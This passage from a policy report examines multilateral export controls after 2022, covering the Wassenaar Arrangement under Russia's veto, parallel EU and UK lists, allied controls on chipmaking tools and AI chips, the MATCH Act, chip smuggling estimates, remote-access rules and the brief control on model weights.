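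3. Italy approves the sale on 1 June 2012. Because Germany refused an "essentially identical" transaction within the previous three years, Italy must tell the other members by 31 July.

Officials call the Italian sale an undercut. Germany can complain, but the machine may already be in China by the time the notice arrives. The rule works mainly by making undercuts embarrassing and by ensuring that a government knows when it is approving one.

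Small changes to the example would leave Germany knowing much less. If the machine were only on the basic list, Germany would report its refusal in a twice-yearly summary that omits the buyer's name, and Italy would not have to report the undercut. If no German firm had applied for a licence, Germany would have nothing to refuse and would learn of the Italian sale only from another twice-yearly summary, which lists goods, quantities and destination countries. If the shipyard were in Russia, which is a member, neither government would have to report anything, because the notices cover only sales to non-members.

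### A weaker CoCom or a different body

Wassenaar is clearly weaker than CoCom as a way to keep technology from a particular country. When experts from the 33 countries met in December 1996, RFE/RL (1996) reported that the new organization, unlike CoCom, could not veto exports and that its members were only expected to report them voluntarily.

Wassenaar's defenders can reply that its founders wanted to solve a different problem. CoCom dealt only with exports to communist countries, so its members could sell tanks to the rest of the world without consulting it. Under Wassenaar, governments report every six months on their deliveries of tanks, combat aircraft, warships, missiles and other major weapons to non-members. At their first regular plenary, they compared their export policies on Sudan, Central Africa and the former Yugoslavia, and publicly stated that none of them was supplying arms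 to the parties fighting in Afghanistan. A body with these aims needed the large arms exporters, including Russia, as members.

Before Russia's admission, the founders had already planned to give up the veto over individual sales. NonPro Archive's *Pages 7-16 from FCO 177-1303* (2023) summarizes a British file on a meeting in Helsinki in December 1993, almost two years before Russia joined the talks. The plan discussed there left each decision to the exporting government and included a pledge not to direct the arrangement against any state. The Western governments may have written those terms with Russia's future membership in mind, but they were also content to decide their own sales.

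The defence is therefore fair to the arrangement as designed in 1996, but less convincing as an account of how it has worked since Russia invaded Ukraine, a fellow member. The Initial Elements allow members to cooperate against a state whose behaviour becomes "a cause for serious concern", but Russia can block any formal response to its own conduct.

### Consensus after the invasion of Ukraine

Tension among members was already hampering the regimes before 2022. SIPRI noted in its account of 2019 that this tension had particularly affected politically sensitive work, such as sharing intelligence about how countries were trying to buy controlled goods. Governments have reason not to share such intelligence with a group that includes a country they suspect.

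The Wassenaar Arrangement kept working after the invasion. At the plenary later that year, the members still agreed on a new head of the secretariat, the Hungarian diplomat György Molnár, and on which countries would chair the main committees, according to a statement from the Arrangement.

The members have also continued to change the lists. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) describes updated entries for lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment and ceramic composites. The members also dropped controls on some temperature sensors and underwater lights that they no longer considered militarily significant.

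Russia has blocked more important additions. In a June 2026 paper, SIPRI writes that Wassenaar has failed to adopt several major proposals since 2022. It lists quantum computers, semiconductors and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing) as technologies that members discussed there and that governments later controlled without a common decision. Members keep their discussions confidential, so outsiders cannot check who objected to each proposal or why. But the European Commission also blames Russia, and so many governments would probably not have acted outside the regime if they could have agreed within it. SIPRI adds that new entries often took a long time to negotiate even without a Russian veto.

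Consensus also keeps Russia from removing existing controls, so the list stays useful for older technologies while it falls behind on new ones.

Applications for membership face the same obstacle as additions to the list. The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* attributes Montenegro's exclusion to Russia. It also quotes a European Commission report saying that one participating country, unnamed in the report, blocked Albania.

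WorldECR (2024), citing CSIS, reports that in January 2024 American and European officials discussed excluding Russia or carrying on without it, an idea known as "Wassenaar minus one". More than two years later, SIPRI found that proposals for alternative bodies had made little progress.

### Parallel controls outside the regime

Governments instead began to adopt the blocked proposals in their own laws. Controls that a group of like-minded states adopts in parallel, outside a formal regime, are called plurilateral. Each government passes its own rule, so no outsider can veto it.

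France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden adopted national lists covering some emerging technologies. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* notes that such lists may differ in wording, legal form and the goods they cover. Because goods move freely within the European Union, an exporter facing a control in one country can send the goods to another EU country that lacks the control and export them from there. EU law partly addresses this problem. According to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026), a member state may require licences for items on another member's national list.

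In September 2024 the US Commerce Department introduced its own controls on quantum computers, some chipmaking equipment and other advanced technologies. It also created a licence exception that lets firms ship covered goods to countries with equivalent controls without applying for individual licences. Congress had offered neutral countries a similar bargain in 1985 under section 5(k).

### The European Union's 2025 list

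The European Commission wanted a common EU list to replace the separate national ones. But by its own account, it could write uniform controls independently of the international regimes only for cybersurveillance tools, according to WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025), which summarizes a briefing by the European Parliament's researchers. The EU itself does not belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members are individual countries.

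The Commission got around this by relying on promises that member states had made. The EU's dual-use regulation allows it to update the common list to match international commitments. In its explanation of the 2025 update, the European Commission (2025) counted among these "certain commitments that Member States have made as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement" on items that the arrangement had not yet listed. Those governments had promised to control the items whether or not Russia agreed.

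The European Commission adopted the update to the EU's dual-use export control list on 8 September 2025, and the new list took effect on 15 November. Items that lacked international consensus received numbers in a new "500" series, with quantum computers at 4A506. The update also covered chipmaking and testing equipment, advanced computing chips and additive manufacturing machines. The list binds all 27 EU countries, including Cyprus, which is not a member of Wassenaar.

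EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025) reports that Britain adopted similar 500-series entries a month later, from 16 December, having already controlled some of the technologies. The United States had introduced controls on many of the same items earlier, according to CM Trade Law's *European Commission Revises Dual-Use List* (2025).

These parallel controls restore only part of what the Russian veto prevents. Wassenaar requires members to report refused licences only for goods on its own lists. If Japan refuses a licence for a quantum computer that only national laws control, Wassenaar's rules do not require it to tell Britain, or require Britain to report approving essentially the same sale. Governments can share this information voluntarily or set up another channel for it. If they do neither, a buyer can try suppliers in one country after another, and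 each government may judge the application without knowing about the earlier refusals.

### The position in late 2026

The EU has now repeated the procedure. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that the Commission's update of 14 September 2026 combined changes agreed in the regimes in 2025 with further commitments by EU countries. The update added equipment for making and inspecting the masks used in extreme ultraviolet lithography, machines that clean silicon wafers one at a time, and some advanced computing chips. The new rules took effect on 20 November, according to AEB's *Check your material master* (2026).

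Britain again prepared a similar package. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026) separated the changes agreed in the regimes from updates on chipmaking equipment and advanced computing, which it attributed to Britain's "wider international commitments". The government laid the regulations before Parliament on 3 November, to take effect on 1 December, according to Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026).

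Governments therefore use Wassenaar for the controls Russia will accept and parallel national rules for the rest. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, its review of 2025, found no significant effort to dismantle the existing regimes and saw this as a sign that many states still value them. Many countries outside the regimes also use the regimes' lists to guide their own controls, and a small group of allies would find it hard to get nonmembers to follow its lists in the same way.

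Coordination now faces difficulties from the United States as well as Russia. In March 2025 the US Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings and sharply reduced staff contact with foreign governments. Parallel controls require more such contact, because officials have to agree on technical definitions without a common committee to settle them.

SIPRI suggests that members might reconsider China's stalled application to join, which could encourage Beijing to bring its own export controls closer to the common lists. But under the current rules, China could then veto additions to the lists, including controls on the chip technology that several members most want to keep from it.

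## How far the allies have aligned on AI chips since 2022

Countries adopted the most important controls on chip technology outside the Wassenaar Arrangement. The United States wrote its own rules in October 2022 and then asked other supplier countries to write similar ones. Four years later, the Netherlands and Japan restrict sales of many of the same machines but still let their companies service equipment in Chinese factories. In December 2026, Congress was considering a bill to stop this servicing.

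### Where governments can apply controls

No country makes an advanced AI chip alone, so governments can restrict China's supply at several points.

| Control point | What it does | Main suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Do the calculations that train and run AI models | Nvidia and AMD design them in the United States, and TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | Feeds data to an AI chip fast enough to keep it busy | SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, Micron in the United States |
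| Lithography machines | Print circuit patterns on silicon wafers | ASML in the Netherlands, using German optics and lasers |
| Deposition and etching machines | Add thin layers to the wafer and cut patterns into them | Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan |
| Parts and servicing | Keep the machines running | The toolmakers and their suppliers |

The United States can restrict Nvidia's chips without other governments' agreement, because Nvidia, which designs them, is American. It needs their help most to restrict chipmaking tools, above all lithography machines. ASML is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. Most of the arguments since 2022 have been about older deep ultraviolet machines, especially "immersion" models, which print finer patterns through a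 film of water between the lens and the wafer. Chinese factories can make fairly advanced chips on these machines by exposing the same layer several times.

### How American law reaches a machine made abroad

The foreign direct product rule lets Washington act where another government does not. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2024), it covers direct products of American technology and items made in a foreign plant, if the plant or one of its major components is itself such a product. In December 2024 the Commerce Department added two versions of the rule for chipmaking tools. One applies to tools for particular companies on the Entity List, and the other to a set of advanced tools going anywhere in China.

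Suppose a company in Singapore designs an advanced etching machine, builds it without American parts, and sells it to a chip factory in Shanghai. The company could still need an American licence, for these reasons:

1. The machine contains a small control chip from a factory in Taiwan.
2. The Taiwanese factory made that chip with equipment based on American technology.
3. The etching machine is of a type that the rule lists, and it is going to China.

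The second condition is easy to meet. Almost any modern machine contains a chip, and the department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, presumes that every chip has passed through at least one American tool, according to the official text of the change, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The rule can therefore reach most foreign machines of the listed types.

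A Dutch company that ships the same machine from the Netherlands generally needs permission only from the Dutch government. The December 2024 rule exempts more than 30 countries, including the Netherlands, Japan and Germany, and generally leaves licensing to each country's own government.

### From American rules to allied ones

The American rules of October 2022 covered advanced chips, computers containing them, and some of the tools needed to make them. They also limited the help Americans could give Chinese factories in developing or producing such chips. American toolmakers therefore lost sales and service contracts that their Dutch and Japanese competitors could still take.

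In late January 2023, American, Dutch and Japanese officials reached an understanding on chipmaking equipment. Their governments did not publish it, so the best evidence of its terms is the national rules that followed. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment on 23 July 2023. The Netherlands did the same for its more capable immersion lithography machines and some deposition tools on 1 September, almost 11 months after the American rules. Unlike the American rules, the Japanese and Dutch rules did not name China.

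In October 2023 the United States tightened its chip export limits to cover chips that Nvidia had redesigned for Chinese customers, and extended its controls to more chipmaking tools. It also claimed control over sales of two older ASML immersion lithography machines to advanced Chinese factories. Under American pressure, the Dutch government began licensing those machines in September 2024, and ASML then applied for permission to The Hague instead of Washington.

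By the end of 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security considered the controls effective but incomplete. It found that Chinese companies of concern were still buying foreign tools that depended on American technology. Its December 2024 rules extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory and more tools. China responded by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, the law firm Holland & Knight (2024) reports.

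These rules exempt allies without requiring identical controls. The bureau explained that the exempt governments belong to multilateral control regimes and have the legal authority to control the most important tools, and it was trusting them to use that authority. Companies in other countries can avoid the American licence requirement for some tools if their government adopts equivalent controls.

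South Korea and Taiwan are not on the exempt list, and American law applies more directly to their companies. SK Hynix and Samsung need an American licence to sell high-bandwidth memory to China, even if South Korean law allows the sale. American rules also limit the chips TSMC can make for Chinese customers, and in January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) issued another rule to help chip factories and packaging firms comply with those limits. Taiwan has also imposed its own controls, adding Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted buyers in June 2025.

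Germany has a different role because it makes few complete chipmaking machines. The German companies Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML with optics and lasers, so any limit on ASML's sales also costs German industry. Germany is on the exempt list and applies the EU's control list.

### Servicing, parts and older machines

The largest remaining difference is over servicing. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, the American firms KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials may not service tools in Chinese factories that make advanced chips, but ASML and Tokyo Electron may, even if they could no longer sell those tools there. Servicing can provide up to 25 percent of a toolmaker's income.

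Chipmaking machines need constant maintenance and are expensive to leave idle, so engineers stay at the factory to calibrate them and replace parts. Some experts cited by ChinaTalk think China's most advanced tools would stop working within a year without foreign help. FDD Action, which supports the MATCH Act, more cautiously expects Huawei's machines to become obsolete within a few years.

ChinaTalk doubts that the factories would stop so quickly. ASML and Tokyo Electron mostly employ local engineers in China, who could keep repairing the same machines for a new employer. Parts would be harder to replace. Immersion machines periodically need new lasers, which come mainly from Cymer, owned by ASML, and the Japanese company Gigaphoton. A Chinese firm, Beijing RSLaser, might offer a substitute. China already makes etching and deposition tools close to the standard it needs, though perhaps not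 enough of them. It has no comparable lithography machine.

The allies also do not control every older machine. American and allied rules have used performance limits, so one machine can be restricted while another that does similar work is not. Many restrictions apply only to particular factories or companies. Senator Pete Ricketts, quoted in Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, calls them a patchwork that China easily gets around with front companies.

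### The AI diffusion rule

Washington also had to decide how many AI chips other countries could buy. Since October 2023 it had required licences to export advanced chips to several dozen countries besides China, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, partly because buyers there might pass the chips on.

The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule of January 2025 would have extended this system to the whole world. Companies could have shipped chips freely to 18 allies and partners, including the Netherlands, Japan, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes would have remained cut off. Most other countries would have faced a national limit of roughly 50,000 leading AI chips through 2027, although governments and companies could have qualified for more. The rule would also have restricted exports of the weights of the most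 advanced unpublished AI models, which are the numbers a model learns in training.

This division separated members of the same alliances. Ten EU countries were in the favoured group and the other 17 were not, even though goods move freely among all 27. Poland, a NATO member that borders Ukraine, was among the 17 that faced limits.

In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The administration objected to the burden on American companies and to the damage from giving dozens of friendly countries a lower status. No general system replaced the rule. The 2023 licence requirements continued, and Washington negotiated large sales with individual governments, beginning with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The administration also warned companies that using Huawei's AI chips could break American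 rules, and in July it ordered a programme to promote exports of complete American AI systems.

Separate deals can be tailored to each buyer, but they give other governments little idea of how to get the same treatment. Countries outside CoCom had clearer terms in the 1980s, when the United States tied benefits to five elements of a national control system.

### Nvidia's return to China

While asking allies for tighter controls on chipmaking tools, the United States relaxed its own controls on chips. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2023 limits. It reversed that decision in the summer in return for a share of the revenue. In December 2025 it agreed to allow sales of the much more powerful H200 in return for 25 percent of the proceeds.

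The scale of approved US chip exports to China became public only in November 2026, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licensing records. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department approved exports of about 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026. That was about a quarter of the 3.4 million chips companies had asked to ship. Nvidia made almost 580,000 of the approved chips, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Political Wire's *Officials Approved Sale of 580,000 Nvidia Chips to China* (2026).

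Tencent received approval for 150,000 chips and Alibaba for 75,000. Both are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, as are two other approved buyers, Baidu and the carmaker BYD. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) adds that some buyers joined the list only after their licences were approved.

It is unclear how many of the approved chips reached China. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of them in its latest quarter but then stopped shipping them despite having licences, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026). The approvals are therefore better evidence of American policy than of how much computing power China has.

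That policy was deliberate. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. After the records came out, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended the sales, saying that older Nvidia chips need no further restrictions (ABC News, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026).

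American officials can defend selling chips to China while blocking chipmaking tools. The Bucy report made a similar distinction between finished products and the means to make them. A Chinese company that buys an H200 does not learn how to manufacture one, and it may buy fewer Chinese chips. But AI chips are also a means of production, because developers use them to train models. If the purpose is to slow Chinese AI, as American officials have told their allies, then selling China hundreds of thousands of H200s works against it.

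The relaxation also weakens Washington's case that allies should share the costs of export controls, as American grain sales to Moscow did during the 1982 pipeline dispute. The Dutch government can now point out that Congress wants ASML to lose business in China while Nvidia sells there and the US government takes a share. It is hard to tell how much this has influenced allied governments. Their main public objections to the MATCH Act concern sovereignty and harm to European industry, and they would probably raise both even if Washington had allowed no chip sales to China.

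### The MATCH Act in December 2026

The administration has added few controls since taking office, so Congress has taken the lead. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act on 22 April 2026, less than three weeks after its introduction (AIP, 2026).

The text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives would give allied toolmaking countries 150 days to match American controls. Officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking concrete steps to comply, so some accounts give the deadline as 150 days and others as 240.

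An ally would have to stop sales of all immersion lithography machines to China, whatever their performance. It would also have to ban servicing at covered factories, including remote repairs, software updates and training. The ban would apply to plants linked to SMIC, Huawei and several other companies, and to Chinese toolmakers, which could no longer buy many foreign parts.

If an ally missed the deadline, a machine made there with any controlled American content could fall under American law. The bill would also let officials forbid the use of essential American parts in machines bound for China. Once an ally adopted matching controls, Washington could lift its own for that country, but would have to restore them if the ally later weakened its rules.

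The bill is less sweeping than some have described it. It exempts existing foreign-owned chip plants in China, including those of Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC, and it would expire after five years. ChinaTalk therefore goes too far in saying that the bill would make American controls almost impossible to change, although a future president could not simply cancel them during those five years.

Supporters want to attach the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill. Reuters' *Dutch PM calls proposed US curbs on chipmaking exports to China* (2026) reports that Congress could adopt it in December. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott, whose Banking Committee has the Senate version, endorsed several bills to tighten restrictions on sales of advanced chips to China that committee members want in the same package. If the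 president signed the MATCH Act in late December, the first deadline would fall in late May 2027 and any extension would end in late August.

The Netherlands has lobbied against the US bill for months. In June, *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (NL Times, 2026) reported that Dutch ministers were in Washington to discuss it for the second time in a short period. On 26 November the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the country "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). He warned that ASML, which expects China to account for about 20 percent of its sales this year, might be unable to do business there at all. The cabinet is preparing in case the bill passes.

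Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Xinhua is a Chinese state agency with an interest in publicizing divisions among the allies, but it was relaying a report by Politico. After the meeting, the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed". He also said there was no leakage through Europe. That may be true of banned goods, but the Americans are mainly complaining about servicing, which European law allows.

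On 2 December the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise" and planned to raise it with President Trump at the G20 meeting in Miami. Two days later, The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026) reported that Jetten would also appeal directly to Congress.

### The chip coalition beside CoCom

CoCom's members agreed more about the danger they faced than the chip allies do, especially after the Korean War began. The chip coalition looks more like the China Committee after the armistice, when Washington saw a greater threat than its allies did and the allies resented the cost of acting on it. Allied ministers argue over who should decide on controls, but they do not defend unrestricted sales to China. People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) reports that the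 Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, insisted in Beijing that the Netherlands makes its own export control decisions. This supports Lind and Mastanduno's view that allies will accept a few clearly military controls more readily than a formal anti-Chinese regime.

The governments have no common list, but their separate lists have converged. Japan, the Netherlands and later the EU all restricted advanced chipmaking tools after the United States did. They did so without a treaty, a committee or Russia's consent, which is good evidence in favor of small, informal groups. The servicing gap is evidence against them, because the chip coalition has left it open since 2022, whereas CoCom's members could meet in Paris and argue until they had a common rule.

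Review of individual sales has changed even more. CoCom would have put the H200 sales before every member, and any one of them could have objected. In 2026 Washington approved the sales on its own, and American legislators had to force the release of the figures. The Dutch government likewise decides ASML's licences without an allied vote. This comparison is the strongest support for Wolf and Weinstein's call for a standing regime, because a committee would make each government defend its own exceptions. It would also give the Netherlands and Japan a say over Nvidia's sales, which the US administration seems unlikely to accept after hurrying its own staff through the H200 licences.

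Who bears the costs depends on the product. American toolmakers have given up service work that ASML and Tokyo Electron still do, so the MATCH Act's sponsors have a fair complaint. But the United States has loosened its own restrictions on AI chips and taken a share of the proceeds. During CoCom's early years, Washington was paying for much of Western Europe's recovery and defence while asking it to restrict exports. The MATCH Act would require officials to assess incentives for allies but provides no money for those incentives. Park's argument that the United States must offset its partners' losses fits this record well. The H200 sales also support the view that broad denial will fail, since the country leading the coalition did not keep to it.

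American pressure has worked better on chips than it usually did in CoCom. Washington claimed control over ASML's older immersion machines in 2023, and within a year the Dutch had their own rule. American law also covers South Korean memory without requiring Seoul to act first. These cases support McGuire and others whose arguments rely on control of key suppliers. Withholding a laser or another essential part can stop a machine from being built, while cutting aid under the Battle Act would not by itself have stopped a shipment.

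The pipeline dispute of 1982 is a warning that allies may resist when Washington claims control over their firms. ChinaTalk considers the dispute over chip controls different, because Washington has negotiated with the Dutch and Japanese for years and the loss of Chinese sales threatens particular companies more than national security. Those are real differences, but European governments are again uniting against an American claim to control their firms. They have not yet ordered a company to defy Washington, as France did with Dresser. ASML would find such an order hard to follow while it needs American parts. The United States would also find it hard to punish ASML severely, because American chipmakers and TSMC cannot make their most advanced chips without its machines.

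## Where AI chips and models differ from Cold War technology

CoCom's members controlled machines, materials and, with more difficulty, know-how. Governments that want to restrict AI also have to deal with trained models, which are computer files, and with cloud services, which let customers use chips without owning them. AI's fast-changing products and largely civilian market are less new, because CoCom had trouble with both.

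### Fewer suppliers than for machine tools

Chinese buyers of leading AI chips have less choice of supplier than Soviet buyers of propeller-milling machines had, since the Soviets could approach manufacturers in several countries. Before the American controls, Nvidia supplied about 90 percent of China's AI computing power, according to the research group Epoch AI.

Huawei is the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so a fairer comparison measures computing power in "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips, first shipped in 2022, that would provide the same power. By that measure, Huawei is expected to produce about 880,000 and Nvidia 23 million. The gap is probably wider in practice because Nvidia's software gets more work out of each chip.

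Huawei's worst shortage is of high-bandwidth memory. Its best chip of 2025 used processors made by TSMC and South Korean memory, and Epoch AI assumes Huawei will use up its stockpiles of both this year. With Chinese memory alone, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China made that year, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

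Soviet missile designers could have managed with grinders that spoiled most of their bearings, because they needed only a few good ones. AI developers need hundreds of thousands of chips, so slow and wasteful production hurts them far more.

But with so few suppliers, one government can undo much of the controls' effect. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the American rule of January 2026, which allows case-by-case sales to China of chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200, could permit exports of up to a million chips. An H200 computes about as fast as an H100, so a million of them would provide more computing power than Huawei's entire output for the year.

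### How many chips leak

Unlike Toshiba Machine's giant milling machines, an AI chip fits in one hand, works in any suitable server, and keeps its resale value. Fortune (2026) describes a Florida case in which prosecutors said a fake property company in Tampa was a front for sending 400 Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand.

Other cases are much larger. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a cofounder of the American server maker Supermicro over a scheme involving $2.5 billion of servers. They allege that a front company sent most of them on to China, though the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth there.

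Once a chip is in China, selling it there is legal. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Trade statistics also point to large diversions. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. C4ADS (2026), which investigates illicit networks, found that chips also reach China through university purchases.

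Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed estimate of how many AI chips were smuggled into China through the end of 2025. It uses two methods. The first adds up publicly alleged cases, which come to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusts down for allegations that may be false and up for undetected smuggling. This gives a median of about 530,000. The second multiplies the likely number of dealers in China by the likely sales of each, which gives a median of about 700,000. The combined median is 660,000, with a 90 percent chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

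The table compares this estimate with three other quantities. One is the computing capacity of Colossus 2, a Memphis data centre that is among the largest in the world. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) puts it at 1,112,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026.

| Smuggled chips as a share of | Low estimate (290,000) | Median (660,000) | High estimate (1.6 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 26% | 59% | 144% |
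| Huawei's expected output in 2026 | 33% | 75% | 182% |
| Nvidia's expected output in 2026 | 1% | 3% | 7% |

Smuggling has been a large source of computing power for China, though the amount is small by world standards. The median estimate of smuggled computing power would be about a third of all the AI computing power China has. The range of estimates is wide because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI assumes a share between 10 and 80 percent, with a middle guess of 25 percent based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

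The comparison with Colossus 2 also overstates how useful smuggled chips are. Colossus 2's chips work together in one place, while dealers have described orders of 200 or 300 chips at a time, scattered among many buyers. A few hundred chips are enough to run existing models, but not to train a leading one.

### Checking where a chip is

CoCom's members had to send people to check on the computers they sold, but an AI chip can send back data about itself. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require exported AI chips to include a way to detect whether anyone has diverted them.

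One way to check a chip's location is to have a trusted computer send it a signal and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a computer in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of where the chip is, because a poor connection could also cause the delay.

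In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says staff at Nvidia, which belongs to the association, told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the staff put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

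The bill would let the Commerce Department choose periodic inspections instead of electronic checks. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that a buyer who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence first. Rehman writes as a layperson, but the point is sound. The department would have up to a year to impose the requirement.

Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Senator Tim Scott's approval was the last one needed to attach the bill and two others to the annual defence package. One of the other two, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months.

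Location checks would make it harder for front companies to divert chips, because a chip that stopped responding to the checks would draw attention within days. They would not prevent a Chinese company from using a chip remotely while it stays where its owner said it would be.

### Renting a chip instead of buying one

In March 2025, Chinese engineers reportedly flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models on Nvidia chips in data centres there and take the models home. Fortune (2025) reported that Malaysia's government was looking into the story. Most customers would not need to fly, since they can send their data over the internet.

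American export law mostly allowed companies to sell remote access to chips. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the Bureau of Industry and Security decided in 2009 that selling computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed that view in 2014. Sellers needed no export license because the chip never moved.

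Nobody knows how much computing power Chinese companies rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that they could be using between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. Even the low end is about equal to Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington should make cloud companies identify their customers, because otherwise it cannot tell whether its existing rules work. The Cloud Security Act, a bill introduced in June, would let cloud companies report suspicious customers but not require it, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

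The administration went further on 19 November, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, in any country, that provides large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. Data centres that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days, by mid-February 2027.

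The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, less than a thousandth of Colossus 2. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that linked data centres count as one, so a provider cannot stay under the limit by dividing a customer's work among them.

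The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions. Washington has begun with penalties, whereas in 1987 it rewarded Singapore with easier licensing for improving its own controls.

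A rented chip is in one way easier to control than a smuggled one, because the provider still has the chip and can cut the customer off, though the customer keeps any model it has already trained. CoCom's members could not cut off access to a computer once it reached a Soviet factory.

### Copying a model

Model weights can be in two places at once, since copying a file costs almost nothing and leaves the original intact, whereas a milling machine in Leningrad could not also be at work in Japan.

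A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Seven of Huawei's 950DT chips, with 144 gigabytes of memory each, could barely hold it. Someone with a copy of the file could therefore serve a few users with a small number of chips. Serving millions would take many more, so chip controls still limit how widely a copied model can be used.

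Model weights are also easier to use than most of what Soviet spies collected. Engineers with documents on an American fighter's radar still had to build the radar, while someone who copies a model can run it immediately and train it further. But the weights don't include the training data or the methods used to make the model, so that person learns fairly little from them about making the next model from scratch.

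The United States has tried to control model weights only once. In January 2025, as part of the AI diffusion rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security began controlling the weights of "closed-weight" models, whose developers do not publish them, if the models took more than 10^26 calculations to train. Trade Compliance Resource Hub (2025) reports that exporters needed a licence for every country and that officials were to refuse applications by default.

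The export control on AI model weights never had a practical effect, because the decision by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in May 2025 not to enforce the AI diffusion rule also covered that control, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The November 2026 rule formally removed the entry for weights.

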